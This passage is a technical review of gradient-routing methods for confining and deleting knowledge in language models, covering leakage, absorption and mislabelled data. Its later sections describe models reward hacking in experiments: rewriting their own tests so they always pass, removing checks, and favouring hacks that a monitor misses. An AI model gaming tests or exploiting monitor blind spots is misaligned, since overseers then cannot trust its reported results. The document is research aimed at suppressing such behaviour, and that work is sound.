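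SGTM keeps its designated region running on some text without a forget label, because the region can absorb biology from unlabelled text only while it is on.

This makes the retain label a possible source of leakage. Shilov and colleagues say the label is meant for text the classifier is confident about, but in the Wikipedia experiment they drew the 10% at random from all articles without a biology label. Training on a medical article in that tenth puts its biology into the retained weights, and the region cannot absorb any of it. Choosing articles far from biology, such as those on sport or music, would reduce dependence on the region with less risk of leakage, but it would do less to make medical knowledge independent of the region.

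### The tug of war inside ERA

Negative mask weights create a different problem, which Cloud and colleagues worried about, by training two sets of neurons in opposite directions. ERA trains its original neurons to make "tree" less likely where it is the correct next word, while the added neurons learn to make it more likely.

Suppose the original and added neurons both contribute to the score of "tree" and learn at speeds proportional to their mask weights, −0.75 for the original neurons and 1 for the added ones. To raise the total score by 1, the added neurons have to contribute +4 while the original ones contribute −3. Deleting the added neurons then leaves the score 3 below where it started, which cuts the odds of "tree" to about a twentieth of their starting value. The loss on stories about trees would jump because the retained neurons suppress "tree", even though the jump makes it look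 as if the deleted region held the knowledge.

Whether the retained neurons' suppression of "tree" also counts as leakage depends on how they do it. They could lower the word's probability everywhere without knowing anything about trees, and the retain set would not discourage this because the word never occurs there. To lower it only after "the bird sat in the", they would have to recognise where a tree belongs. They would then hold forget knowledge but use it to make the word less likely, and a little fine-tuning might reverse that effect.

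The reversal affects few words. Of the 20 common words whose mask weights Cloud and colleagues list, only "tree" has a weight below zero.

A control model with the same added neurons but no routing was almost unaffected by the same deletion, so routing must be responsible for the jump in ERA's forget loss. The control can't settle whether suppression explains the jump, because suppression would also be a result of routing.

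Their comparison with a model trained only on the retain set is more informative. If suppression explained the high forget loss, ERA should do especially badly on the routed words, but those were the words on which it beat the retain-only model. So, on average, ERA doesn't predict the routed words worse than a model that was never trained on them. It could still be suppressing them, since the retained neurons might have learned a lot about "tree" and then cancelled only part of it. Cloud and colleagues call the learning dynamics an open question.

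Their sample stories suggest that some knowledge remained after the deletion. An ERA model trained on 1.6 million stories wrote, "they found the toy under a big, and the boy was very happy", where the word "tree" is missing after "big". The retained weights seem to encode what comes before and after the word, which makes sense because ERA routes the word far more strongly than the words around it. A model trained only on the retain set produced no such gaps in its samples, although there are only two samples for each prompt.

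SGTM and GRAM avoid the reversed gradient, since they either pass a gradient or set it to zero. Shilov and colleagues also fit one correction for each token in the vocabulary after ablation, before measuring forget loss, so a model can't get a high loss just by making every Spanish word extremely unlikely. These corrections wouldn't undo suppression that depends on context.

### When two subjects need the same features

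Some of what a model learns from biology articles is also useful for medicine and chemistry. In the Wikipedia experiment, SGTM had a compute penalty of 38% on the neighbouring sciences after ablation, compared with 7% for the weak filter and 67% for the strict one.

The weak filter's 7% is the easiest to interpret, because that model had no region to depend on. It was 10% ahead on general knowledge but fell behind on medicine, chemistry and earth science, presumably because models learn some of those subjects from biology articles. No method of confinement can avoid this harm entirely. Cloud and colleagues accept that removing one capability may necessarily harm others entangled with it, and hope only that routing offers a better trade-off. Roland and colleagues add that clean separation may be impossible by any method when the overlap is large.

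SGTM's 38% is harder to explain, since SGTM used the same biology labels as the weak filter. Part of it is slower learning in general, as SGTM also trails the weak filter by 15 points on general knowledge. Another part may be biology that the region absorbed from medical articles. Shilov and colleagues favour this explanation, which fits SGTM's slightly higher penalty on biology itself (99% against 95%). But the region may also have taken over features that medicine itself needs, so that deleting the region removes too much. The final losses alone can't distinguish between the last two explanations. Shilov and colleagues found much the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with military history and warfare as the forget set, and history, biography and transport as its neighbours.

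Individual facts share features too. In *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective*, an online progress report on removing knowledge from trained models, training a model to forget that Paris is the capital of France also weakened its knowledge that Rome is the capital of Italy, about 75% as much. The effect hardly carried over to languages with other alphabets, so the researchers suspected that the model was mostly forgetting what the English word "capital" meant in that context. They got better results when they updated a weight only if the unlearning gradient and the gradient from ordinary text had the same sign.

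Cloud and colleagues saw similar sharing with gradient routing, though this evidence is informal and concerns a different procedure. In a 303-million-parameter model, they routed the word "California" to one dimension of the residual stream. The words most closely aligned with that dimension came to include Oregon, Texas, Florida and Sacramento, none of which they had routed.

Ordinary text can teach the retained weights any feature it shares with the forget set. In the digits experiment, an encoder kept enough information to rebuild digits it had never seen. A model that learned about Paris only through the designated region would still learn what a capital is from text about Italy and Spain, so deleting the region might remove only the link between France and Paris. A model trained on filtered data would have the same shared features, so they don't count as leakage, but they leave very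 little for someone to put back to restore the deleted knowledge.

### Can shared neurons forget what they memorise?

If shared features are unavoidable, one alternative is to let forget data train the shared neurons and rely on training with ordinary text to gradually remove the unwanted part of what they learn, as Memorization Sinks does.

Ghosal and colleagues first showed why memorised text is hard to remove after training. They compared repeated stories with repeated strings of random tokens. A method that scores each neuron's contribution to a memorised text could find and delete the random strings with little harm to the model. It did much worse on the stories, because the model had memorised them using the same mechanisms it used for stories in general. In a simplified linear model, they prove that gradient descent doesn't converge to the solution that keeps memorisation separate,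 because it is biased towards small weights, and reusing existing features takes less weight than building new ones.

Their remedy works through the forward pass. In each MLP layer, 70% of the neurons are shared and stay on for every text. The other 30% form a pool of sinks, and each document's identifier switches on the same subset of them every time the document appears. Each sink is on for about 30% of documents. A repeated document can update both its sinks and the shared neurons.

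Between two appearances of the story, the shared neurons train on other texts. Nearly all of these reinforce general skills, such as grammar, but none reinforce the story's exact wording, which fades. The sinks are off for most other texts, so they keep more of the wording. When the story returns, the sinks already predict much of it, which leaves a smaller error signal for training the shared neurons. Ghosal and colleagues checked this by repeating a single story every 40 steps. In an ordinary model, the loss on the story kept rising and falling as the model forgot and relearned it. With sinks, the later swings were smaller and the loss stayed lower.

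The separation was only partial, with substantial leakage into the shared neurons. An ordinary model's loss on the repeated stories was close to zero. With the sinks removed, the loss rose to about two thirds of the level in a model that had not memorised the stories. In models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, removing the sinks closed at least half of the gap between repeated and new stories, and performance on new text matched that of ordinary training. The leakage could also shrink. In the small model, the loss on the memorised stories rose again late in training, evidently because the shared neurons were losing some of what they had learned earlier.

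There are good reasons to doubt that this would work for a subject like virology. The wording of one story fades from the shared neurons because no other text repeats it, but virology papers repeat one another's facts, and general biology supports many of them. Training would therefore keep reinforcing a fact that appears in a hundred papers in the shared neurons, much as it reinforces grammar. The paper's theory also supports this doubt, because the amount a model forgets depends on how similar the intervening examples are. Ghosal and colleagues tested only word-for-word memorisation and mention topic labels as future work.

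One result from another method comes close to a test. The joint attention variant of SGTM, which Shilov and colleagues say closely resembles Memorization Sinks, gave a worse trade-off on biology than either filter. The resemblance is loose, because the variant still shields the retained up-projections from biology articles and its region is much smaller than the pool of sinks.

GRAM is arguably closer when every auxiliary batch updates the core. The core then learns from everything, while each module runs on its own topic and only occasionally on other text. In the sweep on the children's stories, this version removed about half as much as filtering did. So shared parameters seem to lose or avoid learning some of a broad topic, but a developer who needs as much removal as filtering achieves would also have to restrict the gradients.

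Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan returned to the problem in 2026 with *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*. According to Roland and colleagues, the new method uses sparse masks to confine many individual facts so that a developer can later remove particular ones, and it was tested at a single model size. GRAM differs in limiting how often forget data can update the shared parameters, to isolate the unwanted capability better. Roland and colleagues think this difference may matter, but they haven't compared the two methods on the same data.

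## Forget examples that nobody labelled, and how much of them escapes

A mask can act only on labelled examples. An unlabelled virology paper therefore trains the whole network, and an audit of the masks won't find anything wrong. How much of the paper's knowledge ends up outside the designated region depends on absorption.

### How absorption works

Cloud and colleagues proposed a mechanism for this in 2024. Routing part of the forget data to a region creates features there that are useful for the whole topic. These features are active on related text whether or not it is labelled, so they improve the model's predictions on all of it. Smaller errors produce smaller gradients, which makes the other weights less likely to learn the same features.

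The network with two hidden units shows the size of the effect. The retained unit fires at 0.5 with an output weight of 0.2, the region's unit fires at 1, and the target is 1. Suppose that labelled examples have already raised the region's output weight from 0 to 0.8, while a mask kept the retained weight at 0.2. When a similar example arrives without a label, the output is

$$y = 0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 1 = 0.9.$$

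The error is now 0.1, down from 0.9 before the region had learned anything. The retained weight's gradient shrinks in proportion, from 0.45 to 0.05, although no mask protects it. The region's weight gets a gradient of 0.1, so the unlabelled example also trains the region a little further. Shilov and colleagues call the process self-reinforcing for this reason.

The table compares three possible states of the region when the unlabelled example arrives. The last column shows how much the retained weight adds to the output if training continues on this example until the error is gone.

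| Region | Error | Gradient of the retained weight | Learned outside the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| On, already specialised | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| On, not yet trained | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| Off or absent | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.90 |

In a large network, the retained units far outnumber those in the region, so they may do much more than a fifth of the remaining learning. But even if they did all of it, they would learn 0.1 from this example when the region is specialised, compared with 0.9 when the region is absent.

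The table also suggests when absorption should fail. Unlabelled examples that arrive early in training, before the region has specialised, should leak more than later ones. A region that predicts its own subject badly will leave large errors for the retained weights to correct. This is a possible drawback of sealing the retained weights too tightly: in the Wikipedia experiment, the fully masked model had a compute penalty of 85% on biology even with its region on, so the region can't have been reducing the errors on biology by very much. (Its penalty after ablation was still higher than the filtered models', so any weakness in absorption didn't show up in the result.)

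The last row also applies to a forget example with a retain label, because SGTM switches the region off for that example. A developer who isn't sure about a document should therefore leave it unlabelled.

### Stories about trees, with some labels missing

Cloud and colleagues tested ERA with missing labels on a 28-million-parameter model. They trained it for one pass over 400,000 stories from a version of TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by a language model. The forget set was every story containing "tree", "forest", "woodland" or their plurals, about 20% of the data. They hid the labels of some of these stories, treated the unlabelled ones as retain data, and trained at least five models for each setting.

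Each method's score is how much it raised the loss on forget stories. For ERA, this is the loss after the deletion minus the loss before it. For filtering, it is the loss of a model trained without the labelled forget stories minus the loss of a model trained on everything. When every forget story was labelled, filtering was the standard to match. Whenever labels were missing, ERA raised the forget loss more than filtering or any other method in the comparison.

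One of those other methods was DEMix, an earlier design that gives each domain its own expert in every MLP layer and runs only one expert per layer on any given text. Cloud and colleagues used two experts. They sent labelled forget stories through the forget expert and all other stories, including the unlabelled forget stories, through the retain expert. DEMix failed unless all the forget stories were labelled. Deleting the forget expert lowered the loss on forget stories, because the retain expert predicted them better than the forget expert did.

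Cloud and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of absorption. The forget expert doesn't run on unlabelled forget stories, so it can't reduce the error on them, and the retain expert has to learn them from scratch. In the small example, the retain expert receives the full gradient of 0.45.

This explanation is probably right, but another weakness of DEMix complicates the comparison. Its forget expert trained only on labelled forget stories, while its retain expert trained on a much larger collection. If the forget expert had too little training, the forget loss would be high before the deletion, and switching to the better-trained retain expert would lower it even if that expert had learned nothing about trees.

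Roland and colleagues found evidence of this weakness when they tested DEMix on their own dataset of children's stories with every story labelled. Its compute ratio was only 0.25 on the core topics and 0.18 on the retained auxiliary topics. They attribute these low ratios to the lack of a shared core, which means each expert has to learn basic language from its own share of the data. A cleaner test of absorption would train the same ERA model twice, once with the added neurons on for unlabelled forget stories and once with them off.

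Comparing ERA with filtering is better, because the filtered model has no designated region to reduce the error when an unlabelled forget story trains its weights. But some of ERA's lead may come from general damage, because its loss on retain stories was higher than with filtering, and the gap grew as more data was routed.

### Spanish stories, with some labels missing

Shilov and colleagues designed their experiment so that the labels were certain. They had Claude 3 Haiku, a language model, translate the English TinyStories (466 million tokens) into Spanish. The translation was longer, at 718 million tokens, because the tokenizer was built mainly for English and breaks Spanish words into more pieces. English was the retain set and Spanish the forget set. They trained a model of 64 million parameters once on both sets together. The designated region was one of the 32 attention heads and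 64 of the 2,048 hidden units in each block.

To simulate a classifier that misses some of the forget data, they moved a chosen percentage of the Spanish stories into the unlabelled set, which also contained three quarters of the English stories. The filtered models were trained on the same unlabelled stories but not on the labelled Spanish ones.

Filtering turned out to be fragile. The filtered model's loss on Spanish dropped quickly when even a small fraction of the Spanish stories got through, while SGTM's fell much more slowly. SGTM also did better than the 2024 variant of gradient routing on both languages, at every percentage tested. (These losses include the token-by-token corrections that follow ablation.)

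With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, SGTM finished with nearly the same Spanish loss as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. Its English loss was somewhat higher, at about the level the filtered model had reached 80% of the way through training. To check whether this explained the high Spanish loss, Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with a model whose filter had missed 1% of the Spanish, using checkpoints with equal English loss. SGTM still had the higher Spanish loss. This is stronger evidence than the ERA result because the comparison holds general ability roughly constant.

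They also made the opposite error by labelling some English stories as Spanish. SGTM trains only the region on these stories, so the deletion removes what the region learned from them, while a filter discards the stories. Across a wide range of error rates, SGTM removed more Spanish than filtering whenever the classifier missed any of it, and the advantage was particularly large when the classifier caught between 40% and 80%. SGTM usually had the higher English loss, and the gap was widest when the classifier was accurate. Routing is therefore most useful to a developer with poor labels, because with a classifier that catches all the Spanish, filtering would remove just as much and leave the model better at English.

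None of these errors put a Spanish story into the labelled retain set, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when a classifier confidently mislabels Spanish as English and SGTM switches the region off while the model reads it.

### GRAM with half the labels

Roland and colleagues ran a more realistic test by training 400-million-parameter models on web text, code and scientific papers, with the labels hidden on half of the data. GRAM ran and updated the core and all four modules on every unlabelled batch. The comparison methods, filtering and low-rank adapters on a frozen core, treated unlabelled text as core data.

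| Half of the labels missing | Core | Deleted domains |
|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| Frozen core with adapters | not stated | 0.85 |

The figures are compute ratios, averaged over three runs. GRAM scored 0.25 lower than filtering on the deleted domains but only 0.03 lower on core text, so general damage can explain little of the difference on the deleted domains.

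The result is more striking because GRAM's core updated on more restricted text than the filtered model did. At this size, each restricted domain had about 20 million tokens, of which 10 million had no label. Both models trained on those 10 million, but GRAM's core also updated on half of the labelled batches. If the threefold oversampling of virology multiplies the number of batches, that adds another 15 million tokens. GRAM's core apparently learned less from about 25 million tokens with the modules running than the filtered model learned from 10 million without them.

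GRAM's 0.60 probably still includes some leakage. With full labelling, the frozen core scored 0.61 at 200 million parameters, and the leak-free level at 400 million is probably lower, because that level falls as models grow.

GRAM needed a different architecture to do well here. Roland and colleagues shrank each module from about 10% of the ordinary model's MLP to 1.25%, and the core MLP to 95%, so that together they matched the size of an ordinary MLP. They don't explain why they made the modules smaller. A plausible reason is that all the modules now trained on half of the general text, and a large module would have absorbed general knowledge that the core needed after the deletion. A developer with incomplete labels may therefore have to choose a region large enough to learn its subject but too small to learn much else.

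Roland and colleagues attribute GRAM's advantage to absorption, but they list as an open question whether direct investigation would support this explanation. Their experiment measured how much capability remained after the deletion, which is what a developer most needs to know. It didn't track which parameters stored what the model learned from each unlabelled paper.

### Measuring leakage in tokens

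To measure leakage, Shilov and colleagues convert a loss into an amount of forget data. Let $u$ be the number of unlabelled forget tokens in a routed run, and let $\ell_{\text{ablated}}$ be the model's loss on held-out forget text after the deletion. Then train ordinary models on the same retain data with increasing amounts of forget data added, and let $\ell_{\text{ordinary}}(n)$ be the loss of the one that trained on $n$ forget tokens. Leakage is

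$$\text{Leakage} = \frac{n}{u}, \qquad \text{with } n \text{ chosen so that } \ell_{\text{ordinary}}(n) = \ell_{\text{ablated}}.$$

Finding $n$ exactly would take too many training runs, so they train ordinary models at several values of $n$ and interpolate linearly between the two with the closest losses.

For example, leaving 20% of the Spanish unlabelled gives $u$ = 144 million tokens. After the deletion, the model's Spanish loss equalled that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so

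$$\text{Leakage} = \frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.0067.$$

By this measure, the retained weights learned as much from 149 unlabelled tokens as an ordinary model would learn from one. Filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because the filtered model is an ordinary model trained on whatever the filter missed. A filter would have to catch 99.87% of the 718 million Spanish tokens in the data to leave only 965,000.

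For the model with 64 million parameters, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 as the unlabelled share rose to 40%. With a 40% share and leakage of 0.02, 287 million unlabelled tokens would have the effect of 5.7 million.

### What could distort the metric

The objections that follow are inferences from the definition and the set-up, not findings that Shilov and colleagues report.

Shilov and colleagues calculated the leakage figures from losses without the token-by-token corrections, which they left out to simplify the comparison between model sizes. But deleting the region can make Spanish words far too improbable even where the retained weights contain some information about how those words fit together. That raises the Spanish loss, so the metric matches the model with an ordinary one trained on less Spanish. Ordinary models trained on very little Spanish also give Spanish words low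 probabilities, so part of the distortion may cancel out. Repeating the calculation with corrected losses for both models would show how much.

General damage to a model also lowers its measured leakage. The ordinary models used to set the scale have no region removed, and they predict English better than SGTM's model does. Some of SGTM's Spanish loss may come from the same weakness. For example, replacing all of a model's weights with random numbers would give a leakage of zero, since the model would predict Spanish no better than one that had never seen any. A fairer calculation would stop training the ordinary models early, when their English loss equals that of the ablated model. The comparison at equal English loss, with 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, shows that damage doesn't fully explain SGTM's advantage there, but it doesn't give a corrected leakage figure for 20% or 40%.

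Labelled Spanish stories distort the metric in the other direction, because the mask does not stop them from updating the embedding table and the normalisation weights. What these parameters learn helps the ablated model and so increases $n$, but $u$ counts only the unlabelled tokens. The metric therefore counts leakage from the labelled stories as leakage from the unlabelled text.

The effect should be most visible when few labels are missing. If the retained weights learned as much from the labelled stories alone as from 100,000 ordinary tokens, those stories would add only 0.0007 to the leakage with 20% of the Spanish unlabelled. With 1% unlabelled, they would add 0.014, most of the way to the top of the reported range. The metric can't show whether the mask itself leaks, because it divides by zero when every story is labelled.

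The ratio of tokens also differs from the ratio of skill, because the first million tokens of a language teach a model much more than the hundredth million. Suppose that, above 10,000 tokens, each tenfold increase in Spanish text lowered the loss by the same amount. A model trained on 965,000 tokens would then get almost half of the improvement between 10,000 and 144 million tokens, even though the leakage is below 1%. SGTM's measured Spanish loss barely fell with up to 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, which suggests that the model learned much less Spanish than this example implies. Developers who report leakage should still report the loss next to it.

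These distortions push the figure in different directions, so 0.0067 is neither an upper nor a lower limit on what escaped. It is best read as strong evidence that the region took up most of the learning from unlabelled Spanish, though the exact amount that escaped is uncertain.

### Larger models leaked less

Shilov and colleagues measured leakage in models of four sizes, from 8 million to 64 million parameters. The larger models had lower leakage at every unlabelled share they tested, even though the region had the same number of heads and hidden units in every model. It held an eighth of each block's hidden units in the smallest model and a thirty-second in the largest.

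If the trend continued, routing would have a major advantage over filtering. Shilov and colleagues cite research on data poisoning in which the number of malicious examples needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. A filter would then have to catch a larger fraction of the bad documents as the dataset grew, whereas routing would tolerate missed documents.

However, the smaller models also had a much larger share of their parameters in the embedding table, which labelled Spanish could update. More leakage through the table in those models would produce the same trend even if absorption didn't improve with size.

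The larger models also trained for longer, from 3,989 steps for the smallest to 33,120 for the largest, because the amount of data grew with the number of parameters. Suppose that the region needs 500 steps to specialise in either model, and that all unlabelled Spanish leaks during those steps and none leaks afterwards. The smallest model would then leak 12.5% of its unlabelled Spanish and the largest 1.5%. The real process is surely less abrupt, but a fixed delay like this could make leakage fall as the training run gets longer.

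An experiment could separate these causes by training the different sizes on the same number of tokens and preventing labelled Spanish from updating the embedding table. The cause may not matter much to a developer who always trains larger models on more data, provided that the trend holds. But the evidence only covers models of up to 64 million parameters, and Roland and colleagues tried missing labels at only one size.

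### Where the gradients go

The deletion results show that less forget knowledge remains than filtering would leave, but they don't show the updates that produced this outcome. Shilov and colleagues looked at the updates directly. They took a bilingual SGTM model that had trained with perfect labels, gave it held-out English and Spanish stories, and computed the gradients with every mask removed, as if the stories were unlabelled. For each story they then divided the size of the gradient by the size of the weights, separately for the region and for the retained parameters:

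$$\text{relative gradient norm} = \frac{\lVert \nabla_\theta L \rVert}{\lVert \theta \rVert}.$$

Spanish stories produced larger relative gradients in the designated region than in the retained parameters, while English stories produced larger relative gradients in the retained parameters. The region's gradients were also much larger on Spanish than on English. These results are what we would expect if absorption occurs, and Shilov and colleagues take them as confirmation that it does.

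In the retained parameters, gradients were only slightly larger for English than for Spanish. Yet these parameters seem to have learned little from unlabelled Spanish, since the Spanish loss after deletion hardly fell when up to 20% of the labels were missing. Gradient size alone would not explain this, so Shilov and colleagues conclude that gradient direction probably matters too, and leave this for future work.

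Direction matters because a hundred updates of length 1 move the weights a distance of 100 if they all point the same way, but only about 10 if they point in unrelated directions. A Spanish story might also push the retained weights towards something useful in both languages, such as keeping track of which character is speaking. That update could be large without teaching the model any Spanish.

Dividing by the size of the weights also hides how much larger the retained part is. The blocks of the 64-million-parameter model have about 31 retained weights for every weight in the region. If the typical weight is equally large in both parts, equal relative gradient norms mean the retained gradient is more than five times as large in absolute terms. So the larger relative gradient in the region doesn't show that most of the total change happened there.

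A more direct measure would ask whether an update made with the region on improves the model's Spanish with the region off. Let $L_{\text{on}}$ be the loss on one Spanish story with the region running, and $L_{\text{off}}$ the loss on another with the region deleted. For a small step of plain gradient descent at learning rate $\eta$, the effect on the ablated model is approximately

$$\Delta L_{\text{off}} \approx -\eta\; \nabla_{\text{retained}} L_{\text{on}} \cdot \nabla_{\text{retained}} L_{\text{off}}.$$

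A positive product means the story leaks, and a product near zero means the update doesn't improve the model's Spanish after the deletion, however large the update is. In the example with two units, the gradient of the retained weight is −0.05 with the specialised region on and −0.45 with it off. Their product is 0.0225, but it would have been 0.2025, nine times as large, if the region had been absent during training. Averaging this product over many stories at several points in training would show how much escapes before the region has specialised, which a measurement on a finished model can't show.

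### Why random gaps are the easy case

All of these experiments hid labels without regard to what the examples contained, which is the most favourable case for absorption. If a fact appears in ten documents and each has a 20% chance of losing its label, the chance that all ten lose it is about one in ten million. Even with half the labels missing, it is only one in 1,024. The region is therefore trained on labelled examples of nearly everything it will need to absorb from unlabelled ones.

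Spanish makes this even easier, because almost any labelled Spanish story teaches vocabulary and grammar that are useful for all the others. A real classifier tends to miss the same kind of document repeatedly, and Ward and colleagues distinguish these systematic misses from random label noise.

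## Labels that miss in a pattern, and routing in a model that is already trained

Suppose a classifier catches virology papers in English but misses those in French. The designated region learns only from the English papers before it processes the French ones, so how much it can absorb from the French papers depends on the features they share with the English ones.

The network with two hidden units shows how quickly the protection weakens. Labelled examples have again raised the region's output weight to 0.8, while the retained weight is still 0.2. The region's unit has an activation of 1 on the labelled kind of example and a lower activation on the missed kind.

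| Region's unit on the missed kind | Error | Learned outside the region |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.90 |

Halving the unit's response causes twelve times as much knowledge to leak outside the region, because the error starts out larger and the region then makes a smaller share of the correction. More labelled papers in English would barely reduce this leakage.

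### A gap that the policy can see

Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty because the network being trained, called the policy, generates its own training data. Its behaviour earns a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, so the policy may drift towards behaviour that the labels miss.

Cloud and colleagues tested this in 2024 on a grid of 25 squares, with a diamond on one square and a ghost on another. They wanted a policy that goes to the diamond and avoids the ghost. But the supervisor could tell whether the policy had reached the diamond or the ghost only if that square was under oversight. Each square had a set probability of being under oversight, and the policy could see which squares were.

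Ordinary training gave a reward of −1 for reaching a ghost under oversight and +1 for reaching a ghost or a diamond in any other case. The policy learned to avoid ghosts under oversight and to walk to other ghosts when they were closer than the diamond.

The routed policy earned +1 for either object, with or without oversight. It had two experts, and a gate $\Gamma$ between 0 and 1 mixed their outputs:

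$$h = \Gamma\,E_{\text{diamond}} + (1-\Gamma)\,E_{\text{ghost}}.$$

When the supervisor knew which object the policy had reached, only the matching expert learned from the episode, and an extra loss trained the gate to select it. Other episodes trained both experts. After training, the researchers fixed $\Gamma$ at 1, which removed the ghost expert.

The remaining policy outperformed the other methods with oversight as low as 1%. With 5% oversight, it did about as well as they did with six times as much. Training only on labelled episodes failed to produce the intended behaviour when oversight was below 40%, no matter how long it continued. The gate was also necessary. Without it, the experts specialised early in training and then mostly lost their specialisation.

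The ablated policy almost never headed for a ghost alone, but it would walk into one that lay on the shortest path to the diamond. The diamond expert's reward had not trained it to avoid ghosts, so walking into them isn't evidence of leakage.

The experiment is easier than the case of the French papers in one important way. Ghosts with and without oversight look the same apart from the indicator, so labelled episodes were enough to train the ghost expert. Both kinds of ghost also earned the same reward, so training did not push the policy to treat them differently.

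### Routing reward hacks into an adapter

Ward and colleagues studied labels that miss whole kinds of behaviour. Their forget set consists of reward hacks, which are attempts that earn a high reward in a way the developer didn't intend. A monitor flags some kinds of hack but never others. If the developer deducts reward for flagged hacks, the model can learn to use the kinds the monitor misses.

Their method, Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning (GRAFT), leaves the reward alone and uses the flags only to decide which weights to update. It freezes a pretrained model and adds two groups of hidden units, a retain adapter and a forget adapter, to every MLP:

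$$\text{output} = \text{MLP}(x) + g_R(x) + g_F(x).$$

The forget adapter is the designated region. The retained parameters are the frozen model and the retain adapter. In the 8-billion-parameter model, each adapter has 64 units per layer and 28 million weights, about 0.35% of the model.

| Training attempt | Adapters running | Retain adapter | Forget adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Both | No update | Double update |
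| Not flagged | Both | Normal update | Normal update |
| Anchor task | Retain adapter only | Normal update | No update |

Anchor tasks train the model in the form that the developer will keep, ideally on problems that offer no chance to hack.

The double update keeps the monitor from accidentally acting as a reward signal. Without it, blocking one of two equal adapters would halve the total update towards a flagged hack, so training would reinforce unflagged hacks more strongly than flagged ones.

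The method also changes the average used to score attempts. Training normally scores each attempt by its reward minus the average reward for several attempts at the same prompt. Suppose two flagged hacks and an honest solution each earn 1, and an honest failure earns 0. The average is 0.75, so the two honest attempts, which are the ones that update the retain adapter, score 0.25 and −0.75. On balance, they push the adapter away from its own behaviour. Ward and colleagues leave the flagged hacks out of the average, which makes the scores 0.5 and −0.5.

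The optimizer normally divides updates by gradient size, which would cancel the doubling, so GRAFT also estimates that size from the gradients before routing. This lets flagged hacks slightly influence the retained weights despite the mask. As with gradient clipping, they can affect how far a retained weight moves but not its direction.

The kind of adapter also matters, since the behaviours separated less well when Ward and colleagues tried low-rank adapters. Two such adapters on a matrix $W$ produce the sum $W+\Delta_1+\Delta_2$. If each $\Delta$ could be any matrix, the loss would have the same gradient with respect to both, and every unflagged attempt would train them identically. Ward and colleagues expect a weaker version of this problem at low rank. Adapters made of separate hidden units avoid it because each has its own internal activations.

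### A model that rewrites its own tests

The largest reinforcement-learning experiment used Qwen3-8B, an open language model. Given some whole numbers and a target, the model had to write an arithmetic expression that used each number once and equaled the target. It also returned the code that tested its answer, and it earned full reward if the answer passed. It could cheat by writing a test that always passes, removing the check on which numbers it used, or substituting an easier problem. The monitor caught every case of the first hack and no cases of the other two.

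| Model | Share of attempts that hack |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 4.7% |
| Penalty for flagged hacks | About 26%, by removing the check |
| Both adapters trained on everything, one then removed | About 22% |
| GRAFT before ablation | Up to 38%, by writing a test that always passes |
| GRAFT after ablation | 1.6% |

On a version of the task that made hacking impossible, the ablated model solved about 16 percentage points more of the problems than the starting model did, which was similar to the best alternatives. Without intervention, the model hacked on most attempts, and two of three runs collapsed.

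GRAFT's advantage depends on the task. When only half of the prompts allowed hacks, inoculation prompting did as well as GRAFT. Inoculation prompting means requesting or permitting the hack in the training prompt, then dropping that instruction after training.

The hacks that the monitor missed never became common, even with both adapters running. The model was already earning full reward with the flagged hack, so training gave it little incentive to learn another. GRAFT therefore kept the missed hacks rare, and the experiment provides little evidence about whether the forget adapter would have absorbed them.

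The forget adapter had evidently learned something more general than the flagged hack. On one set of other coding problems, the model hacked on 39.6% of attempts with the adapter on, compared with 11.5% for the starting model and 9.9% after ablation. It mostly did this by copying the expected answers into its code, which the training task didn't allow. But Ward and colleagues also tried five prompt formats that differed more from the training format, and in four of them the adapter changed the hack rate by about 2 percentage points or less.

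### When the missed hack is the popular one

Six smaller tasks with the 135-million-parameter model SmolLM2 come closer to testing a systematic gap, because in some of them the model kept producing hacks that the monitor missed throughout training. In one task, the model answered questions about household objects and earned a bonus for each use of "indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite" when the question was about colour. The monitor missed "indeed". Penalising flagged answers taught the model to say "indeed" consistently, whereas the model trained with GRAFT hardly hacked after ablation.

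The retain adapter had some extra help, because a fifth of the attempts were anchor attempts at the same task, with a penalty for flagged hacks. In a separate version, the anchors were prompts that didn't reward hacking. The ablated models in that version still didn't hack, even with 16 ordinary attempts for every anchor.

The most informative result is a failure on an addition task, which rewarded the same four words but had a monitor that caught only "indeed". When Ward and colleagues swapped the caught and missed words, the GRAFT model hacked about 60% of the time. They say a substantial share of the hacks remained detectable in two other tasks, where the same change did little harm.

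The share of hacks that are detectable at the start of training can't be the whole explanation. After the swap, the addition task had the same monitor as the object task, and about a fifth of the initial hacks were detectable in both, yet GRAFT succeeded on the object task and failed on the addition task. The outcome probably depends on which hack becomes most common during training. The researchers had chosen the original blind spots so that ordinary training would produce plenty of detectable hacks, though they didn't tune the split to favour GRAFT. Swapping the words in the addition task may have put the most common hack in the blind spot, leaving the forget adapter with few flagged examples.

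Random misses did less damage. Even when the monitor flagged only one in ten detectable hacks, GRAFT often reduced hacking considerably. A developer may therefore gain more from catching a few examples of the most common hack than from catching every example of a rare one.

GRAFT often performed worse on the task itself than a reward penalty did. Unflagged attempts update both adapters, so the deletion can remove useful skills along with the hacks. Without anchor attempts, performance fell almost to zero in two of the six tasks. In a harder version of a sorting task, the model hacked on every prompt, which left no honest attempts to reinforce.

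### What the hack rate says about leakage

Ward and colleagues also used GRAFT to train Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, to imitate recorded attempts at coding tasks. Half of the recordings contained hacks, and a random fifth of those had labels. This tests missing labels at a larger scale, but the labels are missing at random rather than in a pattern.

They then tested each model on 99 new tasks with a prompt telling it to cheat the grader. The ablated model never hacked. The original model and a model trained on perfectly filtered recordings each hacked on about 30% of tasks, and GRAFT without routing hacked on about 80%. GRAFT solved as many tasks honestly as the filtered model. Without the prompt, most methods hacked on less than about 5% of tasks, and GRAFT without routing solved more tasks than GRAFT. Each method had only one training run.

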